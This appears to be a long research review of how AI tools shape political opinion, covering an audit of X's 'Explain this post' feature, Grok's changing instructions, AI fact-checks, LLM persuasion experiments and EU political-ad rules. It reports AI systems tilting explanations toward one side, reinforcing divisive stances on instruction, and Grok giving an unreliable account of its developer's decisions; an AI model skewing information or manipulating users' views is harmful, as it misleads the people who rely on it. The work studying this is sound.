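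A tool can change how opinions develop without being biased. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* models a platform that predicts people's opinions and updates its predictions as those opinions change. Even perfectly accurate predictions make opinions more alike, and they can produce agreement in networks where classical models predict lasting disagreement. They also connect people who would otherwise never exchange information, because the platform learns from all of them together.

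In the model of AI editing, by contrast, the transformation stays the same. Companies retrain their AI models on new text from the internet, which may include posts that earlier models edited. A model with a fixed transformation can't show whether this would strengthen the bias over the years.

Before AI editing, computer scientists used such models to study other ways of influencing a network, such as changing the opinions of a few well-connected people or changing the links between users. *A Survey on Algorithmic Interventions in Opinion Dynamics* (Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) reviews work of this kind. An AI tool can instead alter only the messages that users exchange, leaving the users and links in place. But people on real networks choose whom to talk to, and the wording of messages can affect that choice.

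### When people can change groups

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment on this choice with 711 Americans. Segregation here means that people mostly talk to others who share their opinion. In each of the 80 sessions, 6 to 15 people discussed one of seven political topics, the one on which their opinions were most evenly spread. They talked in chat rooms of three or four people over four three-minute rounds. After each round, they could stay, join another room or open a new one.

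In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages that participants could send, edit or ignore. One version, individual assistance, used only the participant's stance, and its prompt instructed the model to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)". The other version, relational assistance, also used the stances of the other people in the room. Its prompt instructed the model to acknowledge their points, look for common ground and use a cooperative tone, while staying consistent with the participant's view.

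The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the stances of people who shared a room, which runs from −1 to 1. A higher value means more like-minded people are sharing rooms. With relational assistance, segregation fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, a clear difference from the sessions without AI. Individual assistance made no clear difference to segregation, but it widened the gap between rooms' average opinions, which grew even without AI.

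Hardly any of this came from people changing their minds, since only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stated stance. About a third switched rooms after each round, equally often with and without AI, but the mix of people they ended up with differed. Huq and colleagues attribute this to tone. Without AI, people's messages became less positive as the opinions around them grew more distant from their own, and relational assistance largely prevented this. Rooms with many positive messages then tended to become more mixed. The experiment did not vary tone on its own, though, so other features of the suggestions could have kept people together.

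In the model, opinions change and links stay fixed, whereas in the experiment the links changed and opinions hardly did. This suggests that opinions may change more slowly than they do in the model, but it doesn't refute the model, since twelve minutes of chat with strangers is a short time to revise a political view.

In the linear model, if influence is balanced and everyone is equally stubborn, the final average opinion doesn't depend on who is linked to whom. Mixing segregated groups would therefore change how far apart people's opinions remain, but not how far the average shifts. A platform's tool could in principle reduce segregation while moving average opinion to one side, and measuring segregation would detect only the benefit.

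In the experiment, AI wrote 45% of all messages with individual assistance and 37% with relational assistance, and people sent 96% of the suggestions they used unchanged. About a fifth of participants with AI never used a suggestion, but those who relied on it most also sent the most messages. The simulations leave out this link between AI use and activity, since AI users in them gain no influence by posting more often. If heavy users of AI tools also post more on real networks, AI-edited posts will make up a larger share of what people read than AI users make up of the network.

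To test whether advice alone would work, Huq and colleagues showed 154 other people a permanent reminder to acknowledge others' points and be cooperative. The participants' messages became slightly more positive, but segregation didn't fall. These sessions took place in May 2026, most of a year after the others, so participants weren't randomly assigned to the reminder or the AI suggestions. This makes the comparison weaker than the one between the original groups.

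Individual assistance is also harsher than the editing tools on social networks, which companies instruct to preserve a user's meaning, not reinforce it. Both versions ran on the same model, so the contrast between them is best read as evidence of what instructions can do. Huq and colleagues scored the messages' tone but not their stance, so it is unknown whether the cooperative suggestions also made people's positions look milder than they were.

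## An audit of X's "Explain this post"

In the chat-room experiment, changing the instructions changed how the same model affected a group. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether instructions also matter in a tool that a platform has released, X's "Explain this post". X has published the template behind it, so they could rebuild the feature, test it for bias and then remove its guidelines one at a time.

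According to Social Media Today, X was first developing a "Grok Analysis" button, which Elon Musk, X's owner, said would eventually fact-check any post. The file that holds the published template still has "analyze button" in its name, but the template instructs the model to give background rather than a verdict. A fact-check is about whether a claim is true, whereas an explanation can draw on any number of true facts, and the selection can favour one side.

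### How the researchers rebuilt the feature

The researchers drew the posts from the abortion tweets in the collection used for the editing experiment. They kept posts that were still online, used no more than one from each account and balanced the two sides, which left 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They put each post's address into X's template and sent the completed template through xAI's API, which lets outside programmers use Grok in their own software. The version they used, Grok 4.1, could search X and the web.

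The researchers requested five explanations of each of the 78 posts. Every explanation had three bullet points with one claim in each, for a total of 1,170 claims (78 × 5 × 3).

Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the claims into pro-choice, pro-life and neutral. Its prompt contained five examples of each kind. One pro-choice example is a research finding that fetuses probably can't feel pain during the first six months, while one neutral example is the statement that there is significant debate about when a fetus can feel pain. A claim can therefore count as pro-choice or pro-life without expressing an opinion, if it helps one side's case. This is a sensible standard for a tool that supplies facts, but it doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

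### What the explanations supported

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. For pro-life posts, a majority supported the post's side and only 4% opposed it. ThePrint's *AI favors gun control, legalisation of marijuana, and feminism, finds Oxford study* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the research, gives that majority as just over 54%. At that rate, an average of about 1.6 out of three claims would support a pro-life post, compared with about one for a pro-choice post.

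Both kinds of post received far more support than opposition. Someone who opens an explanation because a post seems doubtful will mostly find neutral background or supporting points, and seldom an objection. Directional bias, however, depends on the difference between the two sides, which the researchers measured in two ways.

Support bias is how much more often Grok backs pro-life posts than pro-choice ones:

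support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

Here P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. Opposition bias is how much more often Grok contradicts pro-choice posts than pro-life ones:

opposition bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-life post)

Both would be zero if Grok treated the two sides alike, and positive values mean it favoured the pro-life side. The researchers estimated them with a regression that accounts for similarities between claims about the same post and within the same answer. Support bias was 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38) and opposition bias was 0.04 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08).

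Neither interval includes zero, so there is good evidence of a pro-life lean in this set of posts. Its size is much less certain. The gap in support could be anywhere from 9 to 38 percentage points, because the sample has only 78 posts, and asking about each one five times doesn't make it larger.

### Finding the guideline responsible

A gap like this could come from the posts themselves. For instance, if the pro-life tweets made more factual claims, a search would turn up more material to support them. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. The posts, the model and the judge stayed the same, so a change in the results would point to the missing guideline.

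The guideline that limits Grok to directly relevant context made its claims more neutral, while the one that asks for scientific studies and other evidence produced more claims that took a side. The guideline that asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" mainly shifted claims toward the pro-life side. Adding it to the other three substantially increased the share of pro-life claims and reduced the shares of both pro-choice and neutral ones.

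This guideline raised support bias by 0.20 (interval 0.11 to 0.28) and opposition bias by 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08). No other guideline significantly increased both. Without this guideline, neither bias was statistically distinguishable from zero, which suggests approximate balance, though the sample is too small to rule out a slight lean.

Comparing the results with and without the guideline gives stronger evidence than the original gap. Unusual posts, or a judge too quick to label claims pro-life, would have affected both sets of results, so they can't easily explain why the bias largely disappeared.

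In their public summary, Wachter and colleagues traced the imbalance to the instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary", and The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) repeated this. But the experiment did not test that phrase separately. The researchers removed the whole guideline, which also contains a request to remain objective and the word "based", slang popular on the online right. Deleting one phrase at a time would show which of them matters.

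The audit shows that a platform can give such a tool a political lean with one sentence in a template. X did not need to retrain Grok or mention abortion. Readers cannot tell from the three bullet points that a different sentence in the template would have produced a different selection.

This doesn't show that anyone at X or xAI wanted pro-life explanations. The guideline doesn't mention a topic or party, and its author may only have wanted less predictable answers. Grok may have treated the pro-choice position as the mainstream narrative it was supposed to challenge. On another issue, the same guideline could favour the left. The wording also predates the audit by some time, since a news report reposted on Techyes quotes it from the prompts xAI published in 2025. Companies don't necessarily test a general instruction on every contested issue before they use it.

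Intent would be easier to infer if a company knew about the effect and still kept the sentence. Neither X nor xAI appears to have responded publicly to the audit, and The Next Web's article includes no comment from them. The current version of the study cites web pages accessed in November 2026 and still describes the template as the one deployed on X.

### Limits of the audit

Abortion is only one topic, and the guideline might have a different effect, or none, on explanations of posts about the minimum wage. The posts are also from 2016, six years before the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Users presumably ask about recent posts more often, and Grok would find different articles and replies for those.

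The rebuilt feature may not behave exactly like the one on X. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found in *@Grok Is This True?* that versions of Grok on the API agreed with professional fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did. Tsirtsis and colleagues also used the API, so some of what they measured could be specific to it.

Published instructions can also differ from those in use. According to a July 2025 account, Grok had posted antisemitic remarks because a prompt told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand. That prompt belonged to another part of Grok, but the same mismatch could occur with "Explain this post".

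People might sort some of the claims differently from GPT-5.4. The judge's prompt has only four distinct pro-life examples, because one of the five is a duplicate. This could have affected the exact percentages, but probably not the contrast between sets of guidelines.

The researchers also didn't show the explanations to readers, so the audit establishes a bias in the text but doesn't estimate how much it changes anyone's opinion. In the experiments on summaries, AI text influenced what people discussed, but the summaries on Weibo had no measurable effect on the tone of later posts. Either result could apply to X's explanations.

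### Other changes to Grok's instructions

xAI has often changed the instructions for Grok's chatbot and its public replies as well, and the best-documented cases are from 2025. Early that year, Grok 3 was calling Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation, and a change to its prompt shielded him from such claims, as The Decoder reported. xAI's Igor Babuschkin, whom Willison quotes, attributed the change to an employee who had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. At least at that time, one person could alter how Grok handled a political subject without the company having decided to do so.

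Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok 3 had begun to promote fringe views on climate change that earlier versions had not. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler recognised them as familiar denier arguments. When a reporter asked about the change, Grok attributed it to xAI's efforts to make it politically neutral. This answer is weak evidence about the cause, because a chatbot is not a reliable source on its developer's decisions. xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

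In July 2025, Grok was instructed to assume that some information from the media is biased. Fortune (2025) linked this to complaints that its answers had moved to the right. In one answer, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. A single answer is weak evidence, since Grok might have answered the next user differently.

The New York Times tested Grok more systematically by asking it questions from an ideology survey at different times. The Decoder reports that, by 6 July, xAI was instructing Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025).

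Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so he presumably did not want this shift to the left. General instructions seem to be a powerful but imprecise way to change a model's politics. This makes an unintended lean in "Explain this post" more plausible and suggests that a company would have to test its instructions to know what they do.

The Times found that Grok moved left on abortion in July 2025, while the rebuilt feature leaned pro-life. The results are compatible because the versions of Grok, the instructions and the tasks all differed. Evidently, a survey of a chatbot's opinions is a poor guide to the explanations it writes, just as the models' stated views on atheism were a poor guide to how they edited posts about it.

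### Grok as a fact-checker

X users can also tag Grok below a post and ask whether it is true, and Grok replies in public. Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. A later version of the study used 188 posts and found a much smaller gap, with 57.9% agreement between Grok and the fact-checkers and 59.3% among the fact-checkers themselves (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). In that version, Grok agreed with a fact-checker almost as often as another fact-checker did. The fact-checkers' frequent disagreement also shows that many of these posts have no obvious rating,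 so Grok isn't always wrong when it disagrees with a fact-checker.

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, yet both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and ordinary people. But the two bots gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, and on 13.6% one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false.

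Renault and colleagues also tested how AI fact-checks affect readers, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. Readers of "Explain this post" know they are using Grok, so its explanations might also influence supporters of one party more than the other.

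Wack and Warren collected 47,899 later requests, from January and February 2026. Among the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. The share was similar across subjects, ranging from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. In a smaller sample, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding claims it could not resolve. Agreement was higher than in the earlier study, partly because this comparison left out mixed verdicts. Agreement between two AI systems is also weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people, because both systems may rely on the same faulty sources.

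Readers often can't check those sources. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link, and 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Accuracy on ordinary posts may also be a poor guide to accuracy during a crisis. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok while AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled images from other wars were spreading on X.

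### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes is X's older system for adding context to posts. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's work, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree in their ratings find it helpful. AI programs began writing notes too in September 2025. Indicator found that they wrote an average of 11% of the notes rated helpful in December and about 18% in the first weeks of January 2026.

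*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested such a program on X. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the AI system published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 notes that people had written about the same posts. X labelled the AI notes as AI-written, and more than 42,000 people rated the notes outside any organised experiment.

Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The advantage was almost the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters' comments suggested that the AI notes used more neutral language and cited better sources. The AI notes did best on topics with established authorities, such as health, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

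Despite these ratings, X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the difference. AI programs could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to appear later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 versus 0.18).

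These results show that a language model can write context that people with different politics find fair, though a note rated helpful may still be inaccurate. The results come from one system that the researchers had spent a month refining, and other AI writers may do worse.

X shows readers the text of "Explain this post" without the vote by human raters that AI-written Community Notes must pass. If a change of instructions made an AI writer's notes favour one side, raters on the other side could stop X from displaying them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers made the system faster and increased the number of helpful notes, while people continued to decide which notes X displays.

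Grok is much faster, however. In the sample that Wack and Warren studied, it typically replied in about a minute. Only 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok about displayed a community note, and the typical note appeared more than seven hours after the first question. Grok can also confirm that a post is true, whereas X's rules prevent the display of notes that do so.

Some users may therefore be turning to Grok instead of Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected what would have happened to Community Notes if X had not introduced the Grok bot. In the three months after the bot's launch, there were fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than projected. Other changes at X during those months could have contributed. Renault and colleagues noticed a similar fall in the number of notes but say their data don't show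 what caused it.

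## Targeted political advertising: its effects and its regulation

A sponsor pays for a targeted political advertisement, and the payment leaves a record that connects the sponsor, the message and the audience. Lawmakers have based most of their rules for such advertising on that record. Nobody pays X to explain a post in a particular way, so its explanations leave no such record.

### How an advertisement reaches a chosen voter

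Suppose a political party wants support for a new railway line. It writes two messages, one about shorter commutes and one about construction jobs, and buys space for them on a social network. It sets a budget and describes the people who should see each message, such as commuters aged 30 to 50 in three towns. The platform finds these people using the personal data it holds, including what users entered in their profiles and what it inferred from their behaviour.

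The platform usually narrows the audience further. The budget rarely covers everyone who fits the description, so the platform uses software to predict who is most likely to respond and shows those people the advertisement first. The sponsor doesn't control this step, and the final audience may differ from the one it intended. The platform also records how many people saw the advertisement and how much it cost.

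Meta has made part of this record public since 2018. As it explains in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), political advertisers must prove who they are and where they live, and their advertisements carry a "paid for by" line. Meta's online Ad Library stores each advertisement with information about its targeting and cost.

Targeting became a major concern for lawmakers after the Cambridge Analytica affair. The consulting firm used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election, according to *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024). *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) says the firm reportedly collected the data secretly,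 but links the affair to the Brexit referendum rather than the US election.

The affair raised a privacy objection, because people had not agreed to this use of their data. That objection holds whether or not the advertisements worked. But many people also feared that targeting made political messages unusually persuasive, a claim researchers can test.

### Whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive

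Hackenburg and Margetts tested it with 8,587 people. Each participant answered questions about themselves, and a web application inserted up to nine of their characteristics, such as age and party, into GPT-4's instructions. GPT-4 then wrote a 200-word message for that person on one of four issues. Some participants instead received a message tailored to characteristics they didn't have, and others received GPT-4's best general message. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with a control group.

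| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong characteristics | Best general message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The general message did slightly better on average, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.226). The p-value implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the true effect of tailoring could be anywhere from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.9, which makes a large advantage unlikely. Having GPT-4 tailor messages to more characteristics didn't clearly help either.

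Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The same argument for a policy may work best on almost everybody. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or treated all Democrats, for instance, as if they held the same views. Such a message might put off readers who don't fit the stereotype.

Critics warned against treating this result as proof that AI can't improve personalised persuasion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, noting that they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it.

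*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which GPT-4 was used to try to move Americans away from their existing positions on immigration (1,862 people) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). It used a general message, a tailored message or one of two kinds of conversation. All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring had no clear advantage. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points but could have missed a smaller one.

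A much larger study did find that personalisation had a small advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, 76,977 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers personalised some conversations by giving the model the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. They also trained some models on conversations that included demographic and political information, or used such information to select the most persuasive replies.

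Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. That average is about a twentieth of the 8.34 points by which a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinion. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of the basic instruction.

The comparison probably understates the total value of knowing something about the listener, because a chatbot without personal data can still respond to whatever objections a person types. The 0.43 points are what background information adds to a conversation that is already partly personal. An advertisement can't respond to objections, but the experiments with single messages didn't find a clear advantage from tailoring either.

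For comparison, AI writing assistance added 1.41 points to a paragraph's effect on readers in the British experiments. The studies had different participants and texts, so the figures don't show which kind of influence is stronger in practice. But they give little reason to assume that targeting is the greater concern.

Campaign advertisements can change opinions without being tailored to their viewers. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed some participants a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with AI chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

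The researchers estimated that an advertisement on the minimum wage had an effect of 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. A technical fault had left them without a video on the subject, so they based the advertising estimate on an adjusted result from an earlier experiment. In both cases, they measured opinions immediately after people had watched or chatted as part of a paid survey, whereas a voter scrolling past an advertisement may hardly notice it. Carrella and colleagues cite research covering 59 experiments in which political advertising had small effects regardless of the context, message, sender or receiver.

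### Studies that find a larger advantage

A 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues produced one of the strongest results in favour of targeting. According to MIT News, choosing advertisements by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single advertisement expected to work best overall. If that advertisement moved opinion by 3 points, for example, targeted ones would move it by about 5.1.

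Tappin and colleagues' method helps explain why their results differ from those of the studies of AI messages. Argyle and colleagues note that Tappin's team tested messages in advance and used machine learning to select the ones that worked best for particular groups. GPT-4, by contrast, tailored messages using only a description of the reader. A campaign that can afford to test its messages may therefore gain more from targeting than one that asks a chatbot to tailor them, though the advantage Tappin's team found depended on the issue.

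In another experiment, people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Carrella and colleagues report that GPT-4 with access to its opponent's personal information had 81.7% higher odds of changing the opponent's mind than a human debater. If people changed their minds in 30% of debates with humans, this would correspond to about 44% with GPT-4. GPT-4 without the information also did better than people, though by less, so part of the advantage came from the AI rather than the data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts this result with large studies in which microtargeting added little to strong general instructions.

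Other studies test advertisements matched to people's personalities. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a consistent advantage for matched advertisements across four studies but calls the effects "rather small". In a simulation based on the results, better matching persuaded an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people. The simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement's persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale, and it didn't predict how many would change their vote.

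Carrella and colleagues used similar ratings in three studies with a total of 1,767 people. They selected people with especially high or low openness to new experience and showed them real political advertisements from Facebook. A language model had matched the style of some of the advertisements to this trait. Participants rated the matched advertisements between 0.15 and 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale. The difference would probably have been smaller if the studies had included people with average openness.

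The University of Amsterdam (2025) reported that voters rated advertisements that addressed their concerns as more persuasive, and those that also mentioned a party they favoured as the most persuasive. Such ratings are weaker evidence than a change of opinion, because people may call an advertisement convincing when they already agree with it. Carrella and colleagues defend the ratings by citing research on anti-vaping advertisements, in which high ratings predicted later effects. Tappin's result doesn't depend on such ratings, because his team measured support for policies.

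Tailoring political ads seems to make them a little more persuasive on average, and the gain is larger when a campaign has tested which message suits which group. Much less evidence supports the idea that personal data let campaigns change almost anyone's mind.

Most of these experiments test the wording of a message, but a campaign can also benefit from choosing who sees it. It can discourage an opponent's supporters from voting without changing their views on any issue. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that researchers often miss such effects because they average over the whole population. An advertisement that keeps some members of one group from voting could barely change average turnout but still affect the result of a close election.

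Targeting also allows a party to make different promises to different people. As Carrella and colleagues point out, opponents can't challenge a promise if only its recipients know about it. This is a good reason to make advertisements public even if tailoring them doesn't make them more persuasive.

### What the EU counts as political advertising

The European Union's political advertising regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers advertising in newspapers, on television and on posters as well as online. It regulates the disclosure and targeting of advertisements, but not their content.

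The regulation defines political advertising as a message that is normally provided for payment, through an organisation's in-house work, or as part of an advertising campaign. It covers such messages when they come from a political actor, such as a party, candidate or minister, or from someone acting on their behalf. A message from anyone else counts only if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws and regulations.

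A company's advertisement against a proposed packaging law could therefore count as political even if it mentions no party. A politician's advertisement for a family business would not count, because the definition excludes purely private and purely commercial messages.

The words "and designed" exclude messages that influence politics only by accident. Authorities have to look for evidence of design in features such as a message's content, sponsor, audience and timing. According to the recitals, the explanations at the start of the regulation, authorities can't infer design from a message's effect alone. This is one obstacle to applying these rules to AI writing tools.

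The regulation also excludes political opinions that people express in a personal capacity. A teacher's post objecting to the closure of her school is not an advertisement, but it can be one if a party pays her to write it. When deciding whether an opinion is personal, authorities can also consider whether the person regularly campaigns on political issues or is promoting their own candidacy. The transparency rules don't apply to posts that a platform publishes for free, unless someone else has paid the user for the political advertisement.

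Newspapers and other media have a similar exemption for opinions published under their editorial responsibility. A newspaper can endorse a candidate without labelling the article as an advertisement. The exemption does not apply if a third party pays for the article. An advertisement that later promotes the endorsement could also count as political advertising.

### What voters and researchers can see

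Sponsors must declare that their advertisements are political. Every political advertisement must have a prominent label that names the sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. The label must also identify any election or law the advertisement concerns and disclose any targeting.

The label must lead to a transparency notice that includes how much the sponsor paid, whether the money was public or private and whether it came from outside the EU. If the advertisement was targeted, the notice must also describe the groups selected, the kinds of personal data involved and any use of AI to choose the audience. A voter who sees the railway advertisement could learn that the party aimed it at commuters, and a journalist could look for the version about jobs.

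Publishers must keep these notices for seven years. The regulation also requires a public repository of online political advertisements, which anyone can search by several criteria at once. Very large platforms must make the advertisements they carry available there as soon as they publish them, and smaller publishers must do so within 72 hours.

In the three months before an election, sponsors of advertisements about it must be EU citizens, foreign residents who can vote in it, or EU-based organisations not under foreign control. Fines for breaking the disclosure and sponsorship rules can reach 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover.

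It is unclear how much these disclosures protect individual voters. In the studies by Carrella and colleagues, half of the matched advertisements each participant saw carried a pop-up warning that the text seemed tailored to them. The warning barely reduced the advantage of matched advertisements. Warnings had similarly failed to protect people who wrote with biased assistants.

But those studies didn't test the most important part of the EU label, the sponsor's name, because the researchers removed all information that identified the advertiser. Argyle and colleagues summarise earlier research in which political information generally persuaded people only when there were no strong cues about which group it came from. Naming the party or company behind a message may therefore reduce its influence more than warning people about its style. The public record can also help by letting rivals and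 journalists answer claims that individual voters might accept.

### Limits on the use of personal data

The European Union allows online political advertisers to use personal data for targeting only under three conditions. The company responsible for the data must have collected them from the person concerned, so it can't use data bought from a broker. That person must also have given explicit consent to political advertising, separately from any other consent. Finally, the targeting can't involve profiling with sensitive data, such as data on political opinions, religion, ethnicity or health.

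The same conditions apply when the platform automatically chooses who sees an advertisement first. A sponsor who asks to reach every adult in a country could still be subject to these conditions if the platform uses personal data to decide which adults are most likely to respond.

Someone who refuses consent must be able to use an equivalent version of the service without political advertising. The regulation also bans using personal data to target people the company knows are at least a year below voting age. Parties can still send newsletters to members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to choose among them or to vary the message.

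Facebook data collected covertly, as in the Cambridge Analytica affair, would fail the conditions on collection and consent. The ban on sensitive data also covers some of the most effective targeting in the experiments. Party affiliation, the example MIT News gives for the 70% advantage, reveals a political opinion, so an advertiser couldn't use it for profiling online even with the voter's consent.

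The ban also covers inferences, so a platform that works out from someone's page visits that they are probably religious can't avoid the ban by labelling the category "interested in choral music". It is less clear how the ban applies to personality traits. Openness to experience is not on the list of sensitive data, so targeting people by it could be lawful with their consent, unless the data used also revealed something on the list.

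US and UK rules focus more on identifying the sponsor. US federal rules require political committees to say who paid for their online advertisements, but this requirement generally does not cover online advertisements from other groups that discuss an issue without calling for a candidate's election or defeat. The UK's Elections Act 2022 requires paid political material online to name its promoter and the person or organisation behind it, and extends this to some unpaid material from parties, candidates and registered campaigners. Neither country has an equivalent of the EU's separate consent rule for political advertising or its official public repository.

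### Meta and Google withdraw

Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025, four days before the regulation applied in full. Google stopped carrying political advertisements there at about the same time. Parties and politicians could still post on the platforms, but could no longer pay to reach more people.

Meta blamed the regulation's complexity and legal uncertainty. It objected especially to the limits on targeting and delivery, which it said would make advertisements less relevant. It could have changed its service, but argued that the changed version would not work for advertisers or users and that authorities might not accept it.

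The timing lends some support to the complaint about uncertainty. The European Commission says it adopted the format for labels and notices on 9 July 2025 but published its guidelines on identifying political advertising only in October. Until then, platforms had to prepare without this guidance for a definition that includes attempts to influence legislation.

However, the regulation didn't require Meta to stop selling political advertisements. Meta could have offered them without using personal data, or targeted only users who had consented. The experiments suggest that advertisements that don't use personal data would still persuade people, since general messages did about as well as tailored ones in most of them. But these advertisements would be less efficient in other ways. For example, a local candidate gains nothing from reaching voters in another constituency.

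The German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (Dachwitz, 2026) that Meta's and Google's bans on political advertising also apply to civil society organisations. Because Meta's ban covers social issues, a charity may be unable to advertise a campaign that has nothing to do with an election.

### Hungary's election

Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 tested how well the platforms enforced their own bans. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) documents a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures") that ran 121 political advertisements for five AI-generated videos between 20 February and 10 April.

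Meta classified all 121 as political and removed advertisements individually, but the page kept publishing the same videos in new ones. In 96% of observed cases, a replacement appeared the day the previous advertisement ended or the day after. At one point, 17 advertisements were running with the same video. The campaign stayed almost continuously visible for 50 days.

Meta often acted quickly, responding in less than a day on average and in one to two hours on election day. But its system seems to have treated each advertisement as a separate case. When a new page continued a campaign that Meta had just removed, the company apparently didn't connect the two.

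Google responded worse than Meta did. Researchers reported 15 advertisements to Google with much the same content as material Meta had already removed. Google removed none of them and sent no written reply.

The researchers could reconstruct the Facebook campaign because Meta still publishes its Ad Library, but the library didn't show who operated the pages or when Meta had classified an advertisement as political. A ban is a flawed substitute for disclosure because an advertiser evading it has good reason not to declare that an advertisement is political. Voters then see the advertisement without the label and notice that the law requires.

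Alliance4Europe doesn't estimate how many votes the advertisements changed. The evidence is about enforcement and comes from a few campaigns that researchers noticed rather than a random sample.

Advertisements also got through outside Hungary. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that politicians in Ireland were still advertising on Meta's platforms, and that Meta rejected such advertisements when it learned of them. In the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, a few hundred advertisements that mentioned parties appeared in the months before the September election. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) says that they reached few people and that very few came from official campaigns.

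### The German state elections

In September 2026, Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Berlin elected new state parliaments. Some people had warned at a hearing in the German parliament on implementing the EU regulation that political communication would become poorer. Campaigners told Dachwitz that they had mostly moved their money and effort elsewhere.

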